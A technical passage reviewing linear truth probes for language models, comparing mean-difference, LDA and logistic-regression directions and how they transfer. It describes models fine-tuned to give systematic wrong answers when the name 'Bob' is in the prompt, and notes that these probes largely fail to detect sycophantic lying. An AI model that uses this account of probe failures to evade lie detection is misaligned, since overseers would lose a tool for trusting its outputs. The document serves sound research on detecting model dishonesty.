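A theoretical result on regression seems to favour full correction, though not in every case. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, split each input into a core feature x and a spurious feature y. The label depends only on x, apart from random noise, but y is correlated with x. They measure how much a fitted model relies on y by replacing x with an unrelated value, keeping y, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero on average for least squares without a penalty, provided there are enough examples for a unique solution, but it is generally not zero with a ridge penalty. They also prove that the penalty that minimizes error on data like the training data lies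 in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on y.

Least squares on true/false labels gives the corrected direction, and a ridge penalty moves it back towards δ, so the result applies directly to truth probes. In a two-feature example, x and a spurious feature y each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance of the features with the label, which corresponds to the mean-difference direction, is (1, 0.8). Least squares without a penalty gives (1, 0), which puts no weight on y. A fairly strong ridge penalty that adds 1 to each variance gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.59).

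The zero depends on the assumption that y is uninformative once x is known, which holds in their model because the label is a function of the core feature. For a truth probe, the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the activations, which reflect it imperfectly, so a second feature can add information even when the first is a real truth feature. In the example with the consistent spurious feature, the truth coordinate alone gives 84% accuracy on the training distribution and both coordinates together give 96%, so any method that maximizes accuracy on that distribution will use the spurious coordinate.

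Bombari and Mondelli also treat a spurious feature with a large variance as "simple", meaning easy for a model to learn. This is consistent with the table above because a feature's variance can grow with or without its gap. Multiplying a feature by 3 triples both its gap and its within-class standard deviation, so its separation does not change. In the two-feature regression with the ridge penalty, tripling y raises the measured reliance from 0.19 to 0.40. In the table, the gap stays fixed while the variance grows, so the feature predicts the label less reliably.

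### When the average of a nuisance shifts

A change of topic can also move all the activations by the same vector m, without changing δ or Σ. This leaves the AUROC unchanged but puts the old threshold off-centre by h = wᵀm/√(wᵀΣw) standard deviations, so accuracy becomes

½Φ(D/2 + h) + ½Φ(D/2 − h).

In the worked example, suppose the old nuisance is 3 higher in all the new statements, so m = (1.8, 2.4). The plain probe's accuracy falls from 77.9% to 62.7%. The corrected probe's output depends little on this nuisance, so its accuracy falls only from 94.8% to 94.2%.

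A shift in another direction can instead hurt only the corrected probe. If m = (0, 2), the plain probe is unaffected because it does not use the second coordinate, but the corrected probe's accuracy falls to 63.8%. Only the corrected probe's threshold is wrong, since its AUROC is still 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the plain probe. An experiment that reports only accuracy would therefore make the corrected direction look worse than the plain one.

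Subtracting the mean of the new statements moves the threshold back without any labels. This works only if true and false statements are about as common as they were in the training data. Otherwise the subtracted mean contains part of the truth signal.

### Belrose's argument for the mean difference

The best-known theoretical case for δ comes from a 2023 blog post by Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. It concerns a researcher who wants to change what a model treats as true by adding a vector to its activations, but does not know which direction the model uses. The researcher's labels may also be imperfect, because they contain human misconceptions or because the model uses a concept that is only correlated with truth.

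The post makes one weak assumption about the model's own direction β, which is that a linear predictor βᵀx + α can have a lower average loss on the researcher's labels than any constant prediction. The post calls such a predictor admissible. The loss must be convex, and it must fall as the score of a true statement rises and as the score of a false statement falls. Logistic loss meets both conditions.

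The first theorem states that every admissible predictor has βᵀδ > 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose βᵀδ ≤ 0. The average score of the true statements is then no higher than that of the false ones.
2. Replace each statement's score with the average for its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the average loss.
3. Move both class averages to the overall average. The true statements' score rises or stays the same and the false statements' score falls or stays the same, so the loss again cannot rise.
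4. The result is a constant prediction, so the original predictor was no better than a constant and was not admissible.

A second theorem gives the converse. Any β with βᵀδ > 0 becomes admissible after suitable rescaling and the addition of a constant.

Adding a unit vector u to an activation changes the model's score by βᵀu. This change is positive for every admissible β if u points along δ, but any other direction gives a negative change for some admissible β. The mean-difference direction is therefore the best choice in the worst case. A later EleutherAI post proves a similar result for erasing a concept from the activations.

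The worked example shows the kind of failure the theorem protects against. Suppose δ = (2, 0) and the model uses β = (1, 2), which is admissible after rescaling because βᵀδ = 2. An edit along the corrected direction (2.81, −1.92) changes the model's score by a positive multiple of −1.03, so the model treats statements as less true. An edit along δ raises the score, as intended.

But β = (1, 2) detects truth poorly, with 59% accuracy on these data. The theorem has to cover every direction that is even slightly better than a constant, and a capable model may use a much better one. The theorem also guarantees only the sign of the change. If β is admissible, a version of the predictor scaled down towards the best constant is admissible too, so the change may be arbitrarily small.

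### What the argument implies for transfer

Belrose's theorem for edits holds the probe's data fixed and varies the unknown direction in the model. In transfer, the probe is known and the data vary, so the theorem does not directly cover it. The EleutherAI post ends by noting that reading out concepts with the mean difference also seems robust under distribution shift, and leaves the explanation to future work.

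If the new data have the same mean difference (δ′ = δ), the gap is δᵀδ for the plain probe and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ for the corrected probe. Both gaps are positive for any Σ′, as is the gap of every other admissible probe, so the first theorem gives the plain probe no special advantage in this case.

A different worst-case argument treats the choice of probe as a game. *A Minimax Theorem with Applications to Machine Learning, Signal Processing, and Finance* (Kim and Boyd) studies the fraction xᵀa/√(xᵀBx), which is the transfer formula in different notation. One player chooses x to make the fraction large, and an opponent chooses a and B from a convex set to make it small. The paper proves that this game has a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing their choice. The resulting probe is the ordinary LDA direction for the least favourable means and covariance. *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*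 (Kim, Magnani and Boyd, 2005) shows that convex optimization can find this probe for general convex sets of means and covariances.

Suppose δ′ = δ and all we know about Σ′ is that no direction has a variance above M. The worst covariance is then M times the identity, for which the LDA direction is δ itself. The mean difference is therefore the safest choice when the new covariance can't be predicted from the old one. A probe at an angle θ to δ has a guaranteed separation cos θ times as large. In the worked example, the angle is 34 degrees and the factor is 0.83. The probes that Sadeghi and Becker trained on real activations had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, so their guaranteed separation would be about a quarter to a half of the mean difference's.

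If the new variance can exceed the old one by at most c in any direction, the safest probe is instead (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ, the LDA direction with shrinkage. Shrinkage can therefore be useful even when Σ is known exactly. In the city and Spanish-word example, setting c = 1 lowers accuracy on the training distribution from 94.8% to 92.8% and raises accuracy on the new data from 74.8% to 80.7%.

These guarantees weaken or disappear when δ itself changes to a new value δ′. The sign of the plain probe's gap then depends on δᵀδ′, and that of the corrected probe's on δᵀΣ⁻¹δ′. Marks and Tegmark found that "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. By Belrose's first theorem, every probe that beats a constant on the training data has wᵀδ > 0, so if δ′ = −δ, its gap on the new data is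 negative. With the covariance of the worked example, the plain probe's accuracy would then drop to 22% and the corrected probe's to 5%.

In layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and their negations separated along a roughly perpendicular one. A plain probe is at chance when δ and δ′ are exactly perpendicular, but a corrected probe can still do well. With the noisy spurious feature, for example, δ = (3.2, 1.6) and δ′ = (0.8, −1.6) are perpendicular, and the corrected probe scored 91%.

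That example contradicts the common claim that the mean difference is simply more robust. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, credit Marks and Tegmark with finding that it is "more robust to distribution shifts". The claim holds for spurious features that vary less than truth does within each class, and for new nuisances along directions that had little variance in training. It fails for spurious features with a large within-class variance, where the uncorrected gap in δ causes the error.

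Marks and Tegmark report that mean-difference probes generalize about as well as other probes in the larger models they tested, but worse than logistic regression in the smallest one.

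## What experiments comparing truth probes have found

Lee and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker, found that covariance correction raises AUROC on held-out data from the training datasets. It is harder to tell whether it also helps on new kinds of statements, because most published comparisons change the training data, the layer or the token along with the probe's direction. The most direct test comes from Mallen and colleagues, who trained models to give wrong answers.

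### Models that err on cue

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each of eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions. They trained each copy to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. On product reviews, it was to call a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The answers for Bob are therefore sometimes right, so they are not just the true answers reversed.

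The researchers trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. In a harder version, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to the hard ones they want to know about.

They report the results as performance gap recovered (PGR):

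PGR = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. A PGR of 1 means the probe separates true from false statements in Bob's contexts as well as the ceiling probe does in Alice's, and a PGR of 0 means it does no better than the floor probe. On hard questions the floor averages 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a difference of 0.1 in PGR is only about 0.03 in AUROC.

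| Test | Logistic regression | Mean difference | LDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice to Bob, all questions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Easy to hard, all model weights fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Easy to hard, Mistral 7B, one template | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Easy to hard, Mistral 7B, mixed templates | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Easy to hard, Mistral 7B, standardized templates | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

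LDA scores lower than the mean difference in every row, by 0.01 to 0.30. In the main easy-to-hard test (second row), the AUROCs are about 0.76 for the mean difference and 0.73 for LDA. If the scores were Gaussian, that gap would correspond to roughly two percentage points of accuracy.

The averages also hide a lot of variation between datasets. Two datasets, on capital cities and on book authors, are almost uninformative because the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes, which leaves the PGR's denominator close to zero. On the other nine with results for the easy-to-hard test, the mean difference beat LDA on six, lost on two and tied on one. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time. The subtraction dataset alone accounts for about half of the average gap across the nine. On that dataset, the mean difference had a PGR of 0.68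 and LDA 0.35, or AUROCs of about 0.73 and 0.56.

The change in difficulty seems to matter more for this comparison than the change from Alice to Bob. Adding it lowered PGR by 0.07 for the mean difference and by 0.13 for both LDA and logistic regression. Mallen and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard transfer within Alice's contexts and found that the mean difference did better than conventional linear classifiers, which it did not do in transfer from Alice to Bob.

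One possible reason is that easy arithmetic problems are defined as those with small numbers. The size of the numbers then varies less in the training data than in the full dataset, so a corrected probe can put weight on directions that change as the numbers get larger. Another possible reason is that training only on easy questions can leave fewer examples for estimating Σ.

The Mistral 7B results show that prompt wording can matter a lot. For most datasets, the mixed version picks one of at least ten phrasings at random. The standardized version puts varied, often distracting text inside a fixed frame that ends by asking whether the statement is factually correct. Varied training prompts should help LDA, since it can measure how wording shifts the activations and correct for it. With mixed templates, LDA did about as well as the mean difference, but with standardized ones its AUROC was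 about 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the mean difference. This is the largest gap in the table, although it comes from a single model.

The fine-tuning method also affected the results. In most of the experiment, Mallen and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they instead fine-tuned all the weights of every model except the largest, the mean difference's lead over LDA shrank to 0.02 and logistic regression did best.

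Comparing the mean difference with LDA nearly isolates the covariance correction, because both probes use the same labels and the same token. But the correction uses an estimated Σ, and the paper's description of LDA mentions no shrinkage. On Gaussian data, logistic regression estimates the same direction as LDA, so it should also do poorly if the correction itself is the problem. Instead, it beat LDA by 0.08 on both main tests. Its fixed L2 penalty of 0.001 probably made its correction milder. The result is therefore evidence against LDA as estimated in this experiment, but much weaker evidence against a partial correction.

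The mean difference transferred well, but Mallen and colleagues describe it as relatively poor in-distribution, on held-out easy questions from Alice's contexts. They also tested whether the probes could be used to detect that the model was in a Bob context at all. They collected the probe scores from every layer, fitted a Gaussian to the scores on Alice's easy questions, and flagged prompts whose scores were unusual under that Gaussian. LDA probes, despite their weaker transfer, had an average AUROC of 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression and 0.93 for the mean difference.

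### Eighteen datasets and 400 training questions

A blog post by mishajw, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, covers more kinds of data but only one model, Llama-2-13b-chat. It compares eight ways to find a probe direction, including the mean difference, LDA, logistic regression and several methods that make little or no use of labels. mishajw trained each kind of probe on 18 datasets at 10 layers, about 1,500 probes in total, and tested every probe on every dataset. The datasets include film reviews, news topics, multiple-choice science questions and some of Marks and Tegmark's statements.

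The measure is recovered accuracy, the probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%. In layer 13 and above, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best was a mean-difference probe at layer 21, trained on a dataset of encyclopedia topics, which recovered 92.8% on average. Because it was the best of about 1,500 candidates, its score is weak evidence about mean-difference probes in general. The averages for each method are more informative. Most methods did about equally well, but LDA did clearly worse than the rest.

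mishajw suspected a bug and checked the LDA probe on data from its own training datasets. The sentence that reports the result is garbled, but the point is clear from the exchange below the post. A commenter who refers to *The Geometry of Truth* as their own paper replied that they had found the same thing: LDA improves results in-distribution but generalizes worse than the mean difference. The commenter gave no figures. The published version of that paper does not apply LDA to new datasets, so this remark is the only record of the result.

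Estimation error alone would not produce this reversal, even though each probe had only 400 training questions in a model with 5,120 dimensions and LDA came from scikit-learn, which applies no shrinkage by default. A badly estimated Σ also lowers accuracy on new statements from the training distribution, yet LDA was ahead there. The change of dataset must therefore have removed the benefit of the correction, made the errors in Σ more harmful to accuracy, or both.

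The scoring method may also have favoured the mean difference. For most datasets, mishajw counted a probe as correct if it scored the right answer to a question higher than the wrong ones. Anything that shifts the activations for all answers to a question equally, such as its topic, cancels out in this comparison. This leaves less nuisance variation for a covariance correction to remove, while the errors from estimating Σ remain.

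Logistic regression did not have LDA's poor average, even though both used the same 400 questions. As with the Alice and Bob models, the full correction with an estimated Σ transferred badly, but the correction that comes with logistic regression did not.

### The mean difference and logistic regression

Marks and Tegmark did not use Σ⁻¹δ on new datasets, so their transfer experiments compare plain δ with logistic regression and contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS is an unsupervised method that searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores.

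They trained probes on statements about cities or about the sizes of numbers, with or without the opposite statements, and measured accuracy on their other datasets. The mean difference was less accurate than the other two methods in LLaMA-2-7B, but not in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. In the two larger models, every method was more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations after training on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together, though the two topics have little in common. At this scale, any correction logistic regression made neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt transfer.

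The choice of training data had a clearer effect. Adding negated statements to "cities" improved average accuracy on the other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also helped, and a shared word like "not" cannot explain this gain, because the test sets look nothing like the training set. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature has less influence on the probe when it correlates with truth in opposite directions in the two halves of the training data.

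In one exception, the mean difference did poorly in the 70-billion-parameter model after training on "cities" with its negations, which the paper doesn't explain. A possible reason is that, in the combined data, a spurious feature no longer separates the class means but still varies widely within each class. Unlike δ, logistic regression can tilt away from such a nuisance feature. This doesn't explain why the mean difference did well after training on the two kinds of number statements.

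Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on a dataset called "likely", which consists of nonfactual text that ends in either a probable or an improbable word. These probes were accurate on Spanish translations, where probability and truth are correlated, and did worse than chance on some datasets where they conflict.

### Is the more causal direction the better probe?

Both papers also test what happens when the probe's direction is used to change the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled examples of Spanish translations, then a third statement to label as true or false. While the model processed the third statement, they added the probe's direction to its activations or subtracted it. They measured how far this moved the model's answer on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it had for true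 statements, or the reverse.

Each cell gives the effect of making false statements look true, followed by the effect of making true statements look false:

| Training data | 13B, mean difference | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
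| Larger than | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 1.01 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Likely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

The large advantage of the mean difference in the 13-billion-parameter model therefore extends beyond "cities". In the larger model, logistic regression sometimes had a greater effect than the mean difference.

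The size of the edits explains part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that the edit turns the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. For a probe at an angle θ to δ, this makes the edit cos θ times as long as δ, and its component along δ only cos² θ times as long. If the model responded only to that component, and in proportion to it, an angle of about 65 degrees would be enough to reduce an effect of 0.77 to 0.13. Sadeghi and Becker found angles of this size between δ and their corrected probes, though in other models. Edit size does not explain the results for the larger model, where the logistic regression edit sometimes had a greater effect than the δ edit despite being no longer than δ.

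Mallen and colleagues included LDA in a different intervention, in which they reflected each activation across the plane perpendicular to the probe's direction. This reverses the activation's score relative to the average. The mean difference changed the model's answers much more than LDA or logistic regression did, except in early layers, where the effects were erratic. They suggest that this greater causal relevance may help explain why the mean difference transfers better. The idea comes from causal inference, where researchers have argued that predictors based on the causes of an outcome should generalize to new circumstances better than predictors based on correlations.

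But a reflection also favours directions with high variance, because it moves activations further along them. With the probe scaled to length 1, each activation moves by twice the distance between its score and the average score. In the two-dimensional worked example, the typical move is 3.3 for δ and 1.9 for Σ⁻¹δ. The difference could be much larger on real activations, since the correction moves weight onto directions in which they hardly vary.

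A more basic difficulty is that the intervention measures control over the model's output. Mallen and colleagues scored it against Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, where the probe is meant to track the truth even when the output is wrong. A direction that strongly controls Bob's answers could even be a poor guide to the truth. The effects on the output also don't match the transfer results well across layers. The mean difference transferred best in the middle layers, where its effect on the output was fairly small. The researchers note, however, that the effect may be small there because an edit in a middle layer disturbs all the later ones.

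The other evidence also gives little support to the proposal. In Marks and Tegmark, mean-difference, logistic regression and CCS probes were about equally accurate on Spanish translations, although their causal effects on the same statements differed greatly. Adding "smaller than" statements to training data of "larger than" statements made probes more accurate on the translations, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of the mean-difference direction from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements. The direction from "likely" text had an effect of 0.70 in the same model, although probes trained on that text are unreliable as truth probes.

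Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They obtained directions that separate true from false statements in many domains, and others that do so in only one, then added them to the model's activations while it processed correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Most of the single-domain directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, by 0.05 on average in the difference between log probabilities, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

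Ying and colleagues point out that this test favours directions learned from factual statements, because the general direction also had to cover sycophantic answers. Even so, a direction can work well as a probe across domains but steer the model poorly. The causal results are therefore a good reason to use δ to change a model's answers, but only weak support for preferring it as a probe.

### Choosing a probe for Llama-3.3-70B

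Logistic regression performed best in the most recent comparison of all three methods. Ying and colleagues wanted the best probe design for Llama-3.3-70B, and judged each candidate by its cross-domain AUROC, which measures how well probes trained on one type of truth classify statements of another. The types were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical, with 4,000 ethical statements and roughly 1,200 of each other type.

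They made the choice in stages:

1. With logistic regression, a penalty of α = 1 and activations averaged over the response, they tested every fifth layer and kept the best five.
2. At these five layers, they compared logistic regression, the mean difference and LDA. They combined each with different ways of selecting tokens, and with and without rescaling of the coordinates.
3. Logistic regression on averaged tokens won. They then tried six penalties for it, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴, and chose 10⁻⁴ at layer 33.

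This order favors logistic regression, because that method alone determined which layers the other two could use. LDA may also have had too little data. Five-fold cross-validation on a dataset of 1,200 statements leaves 960 for training, far fewer than the 8,192 dimensions, and the paper does not describe any shrinkage. The paper's result is therefore not evidence against a well-regularized LDA probe.

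It does show that covariance correction can help on some kinds of new data. Logistic regression beat the mean difference, and it did better with a weak penalty, which brings the probe closer to the fully corrected direction, than with a strong one. The domains differ in subject, but in four of the five datasets the same language model wrote the statements, another model presents each one as its answer to the same request for a fact, and the false versions come from the same few kinds of alteration. The nuisance features are therefore likely to behave similarly across these domains, so a correction learned on one should carry over to another.

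The probes transferred much less well to other kinds of lying. The chosen design had an AUROC above 0.95 within each domain and as high as 0.99 when transferred between domains, for example from definitional to empirical truth. But probes trained on the basic types of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic answers.

It is unclear whether plain δ would have done better there, because Ying and colleagues chose among the three methods using only the five basic types. They report that probes from earlier work also failed on sycophantic lying, and the earlier designs they list include Marks and Tegmark's mean difference. So the failure is probably not specific to logistic regression, although those probes used different training data and tokens.

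The training data often matter more than the method used to compute the direction. Liu and colleagues (2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other data. In mishajw's comparison, averages were similar for most methods but varied widely between training datasets. The stress test by von Klinski and colleagues cannot separate the two influences, because its probes differed in both training data and method.

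### Other differences between the experiments

The layer is hard to hold constant across methods. Mallen and colleagues select the earliest layer at which a probe's in-distribution AUROC minus 0.5 is at least 95% of its maximum over all layers. Because this rule uses each probe's own results, it can select different layers for the mean difference and LDA, which could easily affect their ranking. In later layers, some probes trained on Alice prompts followed the model's wrong answers on Bob prompts instead of the truth, even when they had done well on Alice prompts. mishajw avoided the problem by averaging over the same ten layers for every method, although these include early layers where all probes do poorly.

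The penalty can change a paper's conclusions as well as the ranking of its probes. In Llama models, Ying and colleagues found that training a model to be a chat assistant moved sycophantic lying further away from other kinds of falsehood. In two Qwen models, the same effect appeared only when they raised the penalty from 10⁻⁴ to 1. They also used the stronger penalty in the Llama version of this experiment. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model, probes trained on four of the basic types then had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic answers, compared with about 0.55 under the weak penalty. The stronger penalty may have helped by keeping the probe closer to δ, but the two experiments also used somewhat different training data.

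Sample size affects LDA more than the other methods. Unregularized LDA performs close to chance when the number of training examples nearly equals the number of activation dimensions. Mallen and colleagues trained on up to 4,000 examples, and three of their eight models have activations with 4,096 dimensions. On Mistral 7B, one of the three, LDA still recovered 0.70 of the performance gap with a single template. Some regularization in the software may have prevented the collapse, or the easy subset may have been small enough to avoid it. Varying LDA's shrinkage weight at a fixed layer and reporting AUROC on both old and new data would resolve much of this uncertainty, but none of these papers reports such a test.

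The experiments also differ in where they read the activations. Mallen and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, as did mishajw. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop, and Ying and colleagues averaged over the response. Averaging reduces variation from individual words, which changes Σ and how much a correction can help, so a ranking found with averaged activations may not hold for single tokens.

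These experiments measure success in different ways, so their scores are not directly comparable. Marks and Tegmark report accuracy, which depends on the threshold, though centring each dataset removes most of that problem. Random guessing scores above zero on recovered accuracy. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right 62.5% of the time, guessing recovers 80% of its accuracy, which is the level mishajw counts as good generalization. Differences between methods look smaller in recovered accuracy than they would in AUROC, so LDA's low average recovered accuracy may understate how badly it transferred.

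## Using the covariance of other datasets to predict and improve transfer

Whether covariance correction helps on new statements depends on how their mean difference δ′ and covariance Σ′ compare with those of the training data. Researchers with activations from several datasets can at least partly measure these quantities. Some recent work uses them to explain why probes transfer, and older methods from computer vision use them to adjust a classifier to new data.

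### Comparing probes by their scores

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

similarity = w_AᵀΣₓ′w_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣₓ′w_A) √(w_BᵀΣₓ′w_B) ).

Probe A comes from one dataset and probe B from the dataset A will be tested on. Σₓ′ is the total covariance of the test data, including the gap between true and false statements.

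This formula multiplies by the covariance matrix itself, whereas the Mahalanobis distance between two points uses the inverse. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the similarity is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

Two probes can have very different weights and still give similar scores. Suppose both have a weight of 1 on an axis with variance 1. Each also has weights with a combined norm of 3 on axes with variance 0.01, and the two probes use different axes for these. The ordinary cosine between the weight vectors is 0.10, but the correlation between the scores is 0.92, because the activations hardly vary along the axes on which the probes differ.

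In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit to Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The ordinary cosine was near zero both for a pair with excellent transfer (definitional to empirical truth, AUROC 0.99) and for one with poor transfer (sycophantic lying to definitional truth, AUROC 0.60). The difference was smaller for squared rank correlation, which was 0.95 for Mahalanobis similarity and 0.75 for the ordinary cosine.

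Ying and colleagues also simulated five kinds of data in 500 to 1,000 dimensions, with most of the variance in a few of them. Some of the distributions were skewed or had very heavy tails. R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis similarity and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary cosine similarity.

Ying and colleagues left the theory to future work and supplied it four months later in their paper on Mahalanobis cosine similarity. They also repeated the measurement in eight conditions, which covered three models, several layers, and datasets on gender and general language tasks. R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was at least 0.93 in every condition, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. Using only the variances of the coordinates reduced the Mahalanobis R² to 0.44 on the main truth data and to almost zero on the language tasks, so the covariances between coordinates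 are essential. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because multiplying by a covariance matrix depends mostly on its large eigenvalues, which can be estimated well even from a small sample.

### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

If probe B is the LDA direction of the test data, Σₓ′⁻¹δ′, then Σₓ′w_B = δ′ and the numerator of the similarity is w_Aᵀδ′, the gap between probe A's average scores for true and false test statements.

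For equally frequent classes, the correlation between a probe's score and the label is

r = ½wᵀδ′ / √(wᵀΣₓ′w).

Substituting this into the formula for each probe gives

similarity = r_A / r_B.

So the similarity is probe A's correlation with the label, divided by the highest correlation any linear probe can reach on the test data. This step does not require Gaussian data.

If the scores are Gaussian, r_A also determines the separation, 2r_A/√(1 − r_A²), and so the AUROC. With r_B = 0.9:

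| Similarity | r_A | AUROC | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The line is nearly straight because the AUROC and the correlation with the label level off towards 1 in similar ways as the separation grows. Plotting one against the other cancels most of the curvature. Ying and colleagues show that when r_B is close to 1, the slope is 1/√π, or about 0.56, at zero similarity. It rises to 0.63 at a separation of √2 and falls towards zero only near the top of the curve.

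The result depends on using the total covariance. With the within-class covariance, the similarity becomes D′/Δ′, which keeps growing in proportion to the separation while the AUROC levels off. Using it instead of the total covariance lowered R² on the main data from 0.98 to 0.83.

The high R² also depends on probe B being close to the LDA direction. It fell to 0.79 when Ying and colleagues used the plain mean difference as probe B. The two-dimensional worked example, where δ is (2, 0), shows why. The best linear probe has a similarity of 0.72 to plain δ, and a probe that reads only the second coordinate has a similarity of 0.70, although it is no better than chance. Its scores correlate with those of δ because both sets of scores contain the same nuisance feature.

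### An explanation more than a forecast

To compute the similarity, a researcher has to train probe B on labelled statements from the test domain, but could use the same statements to measure probe A's AUROC directly.

Overfitting may also contribute to the very high R². Ying and colleagues trained probe B and computed the covariance on one half of each test dataset, then measured probe A's AUROC on the other half. Each training half had at most about 2,000 statements, in at least 3,584 dimensions. The LDA separations in those halves ranged from 22 to more than 2,700, whereas a separation of about 3.3 is enough for an AUROC of 0.99 on new statements. An LDA probe that overfits this badly almost reproduces its training labels, so r_B is close to 1. The similarity is then nearly equal to probe A's correlation with the labels in the training half, and we would expect that to predict A's AUROC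 in the other half.

If r_B were measured on fresh statements, the points would probably fit a single line less closely, because the slope is proportional to r_B. For a domain where the best probe has an AUROC of 0.95, r_B would be about 0.76. In simulated data with true separations from 0.1 to 2, Ying and colleagues found a different slope for each separation and an overall R² of 0.67. They suggest replacing probe B with an unsupervised probe such as CCS, which would remove the need for labels, but they did not test this.

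A weaker check, which needs no labels, is to compute the correlation between the scores that two probes from different training datasets give to new statements. If both probes have a correlation of at least r with the truth, their scores must have a correlation of at least 2r² − 1. Two probes with uncorrelated scores therefore cannot both have a label correlation above 0.71, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 for balanced Gaussian scores. A low correlation is a warning that at least one of the probes may transfer poorly. It is harder to draw a conclusion from a high correlation, because both probes can rely on the same spurious feature.

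### Do orthogonal probes mean separate truths?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) drew a much stronger conclusion from the ordinary cosine, that language models have several task-specific "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled. They trained logistic regression probes to tell whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven datasets of trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics questions. Probes transferred among the trivia datasets but poorly between most other pairs. Most cosines were below 0.5, and the cosine correlated with transfer performance at 0.59.

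The transfer failures are real under any similarity measure, but it is much less certain that small cosines imply separate truths. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is not close to orthogonal in the 3,584 dimensions of the paper's main model, where two random directions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A small cosine also does not mean that two probes' scores disagree, as the earlier example with a cosine of 0.10 showed.

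Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use an L1 penalty to set most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different coordinates. This is also weak evidence, because when several coordinates carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can change which one it keeps.

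In their most direct test, they tried to combine the probes from six tasks into a good probe for the seventh. They fitted the best combination using labels from the seventh task, and it still did worse than a probe trained directly on that task. But this searches only six dimensions out of 3,584. A direction that works for all seven tasks could easily lie outside those six if each single-task probe learned mostly task-specific features.

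A probe trained on all seven tasks together performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. This fits the argument by Ying and colleagues that a general direction may exist even when probes transfer poorly, because training on one domain may fail to find it.

### Pooling the covariance of several datasets

A correction estimated from one narrow dataset can cancel only the nuisance features that vary in it. Pooling several datasets captures more of these features. The researcher subtracts from each activation the mean of its class in its dataset, stacks the results in a matrix X with n rows, and computes the covariance XᵀX/(n − 2K), where K is the number of datasets. The researcher also replaces δ with the average of the datasets' mean differences.

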